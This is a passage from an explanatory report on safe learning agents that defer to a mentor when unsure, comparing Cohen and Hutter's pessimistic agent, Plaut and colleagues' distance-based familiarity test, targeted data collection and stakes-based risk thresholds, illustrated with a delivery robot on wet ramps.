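Their main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns any event E that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

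1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability the agent assigns to the true world. The product c_E w(μ) is the prior probability of a rival model, μ_E, which matches the true world until E happens and gives no reward afterward. If that probability is one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 keeps the risk below 1%.

The proof works because no evidence can favor the true model over μ_E until E happens. With β close enough to 1, the agent always keeps μ_E among its models. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to define E in advance, so the result also covers harms the designers left out of the reward.

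The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's countable set of models, and that set must include every model within certain limits on computing time and memory. A program must be able to recognize the event E within similar limits. The designers must set β high enough for that event and be able to trust the mentor not to cause it.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Both results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes, and running the agent exactly is intractable for large sets of models. The comparison with the mentor also starts from whatever state the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent can ruin its prospects and still satisfy guarantees of this kind. For example, a robot at the bottom of a river matches its mentor if the mentor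 could do no better from there.

This kind of pessimism can also be overconservative, because the proof applies equally to harmless events, such as the first delivery to a new street. Experience on other streets never makes μ_E less probable relative to the truth, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would wait for its mentor to visit the new street first, which is stricter than the objection's supporters would want. But the protection covers only events that have never happened, so twelve recorded moments on wet ramps would end it for the event of being on a wet ramp.

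Plaut and colleagues use an explicit test of whether a state is familiar, based on distance instead of density. Their agent works out which action it would take, then measures the distance from its current state to the nearest state where it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it asks again. A single earlier answer can therefore make a state familiar. The method relies on "local generalization", the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one state is about as safe in a similar state as the mentor's choice there would be.

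If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's average shortfall in reward and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero as the run gets longer. This result, unlike Cohen and Hutter's, compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and made all the choices. Some such assumption about the mentor is necessary, because Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without one, an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

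The agent may still ask a very large number of questions. Over T steps, with states described by n numbers, the upper bound on questions grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions if n = 1 and 530,000 if n = 10. The agent might ask far fewer, so the bound is of little use to a company deciding how many people to hire. The agent also starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues leave the use of an existing record to future work.

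### Collecting the missing data

The delivery company could also have operators drive the robot on wet ramps. They would need to record only 89 more moments on wet ramps to raise the share from 12 in 100,000 to one in a thousand. That might take a few minutes, but it would not necessarily make the robot safer. If the operators recorded all 89 on one concrete ramp, and the state did not include the ramp's material, the threshold would allow wet steel ramps too.

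This approach also can't make every combination familiar. At most 1,000 states can each make up a thousandth of the data, but 50 conditions can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Requiring 100 examples of each combination, instead of a share of the data, would avoid this limit but would take about 2.1 million recorded moments, 21 times as many as the company has.

Collecting data where the model is likely to be wrong would take less driving. The hallucination signals that Hansen and Wang tested are one way to choose those places. Christiano describes a related method, adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the system on them. How much this can achieve is unknown, and Christiano notes that human demonstrations are expensive.

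Targeted collection also loses the main advantage of offline learning, because somebody has to enter the risky situation. The company could limit the danger by testing on a closed course with both concrete and steel ramps. If the tests cost 10,000 and let the robot sort situations perfectly, saving 0.76 per unfamiliar situation, the company would recover the cost after about 13,000 such situations.

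### Thresholds set by the stakes

A company could instead let the acceptable risk depend on how much an error would cost. If stopping costs S and an error costs C, acting costs less on average when the probability of error is below S/C. With S = 1, the limit is 5% for an error that costs 20, 0.5% for one that costs 200, and 0.05% for one that costs 2,000. The robot might then use a wet ramp that ends in a meadow but avoid an equally slippery one that ends at a busy road. A density threshold would treat the two ramps alike if they were equally rare in the data.

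This rule loses the least from unnecessary stops, but it needs the most information. Someone has to assign a value to each kind of harm, including harms to people who are not customers. The robot also needs a reliable estimate of its own error rate. If that estimate comes from agreement among several models, Christiano thinks the system will often have to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, which would bring back some of the stops the rule was meant to remove.

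The estimate is hardest to check when errors would do the most harm, because a lower limit on the error rate takes more trials to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the company needs about 60 independent trials without an error. For a limit of 0.05%, it needs about 6,000, which is 500 times the number of wet-ramp moments in its logs.
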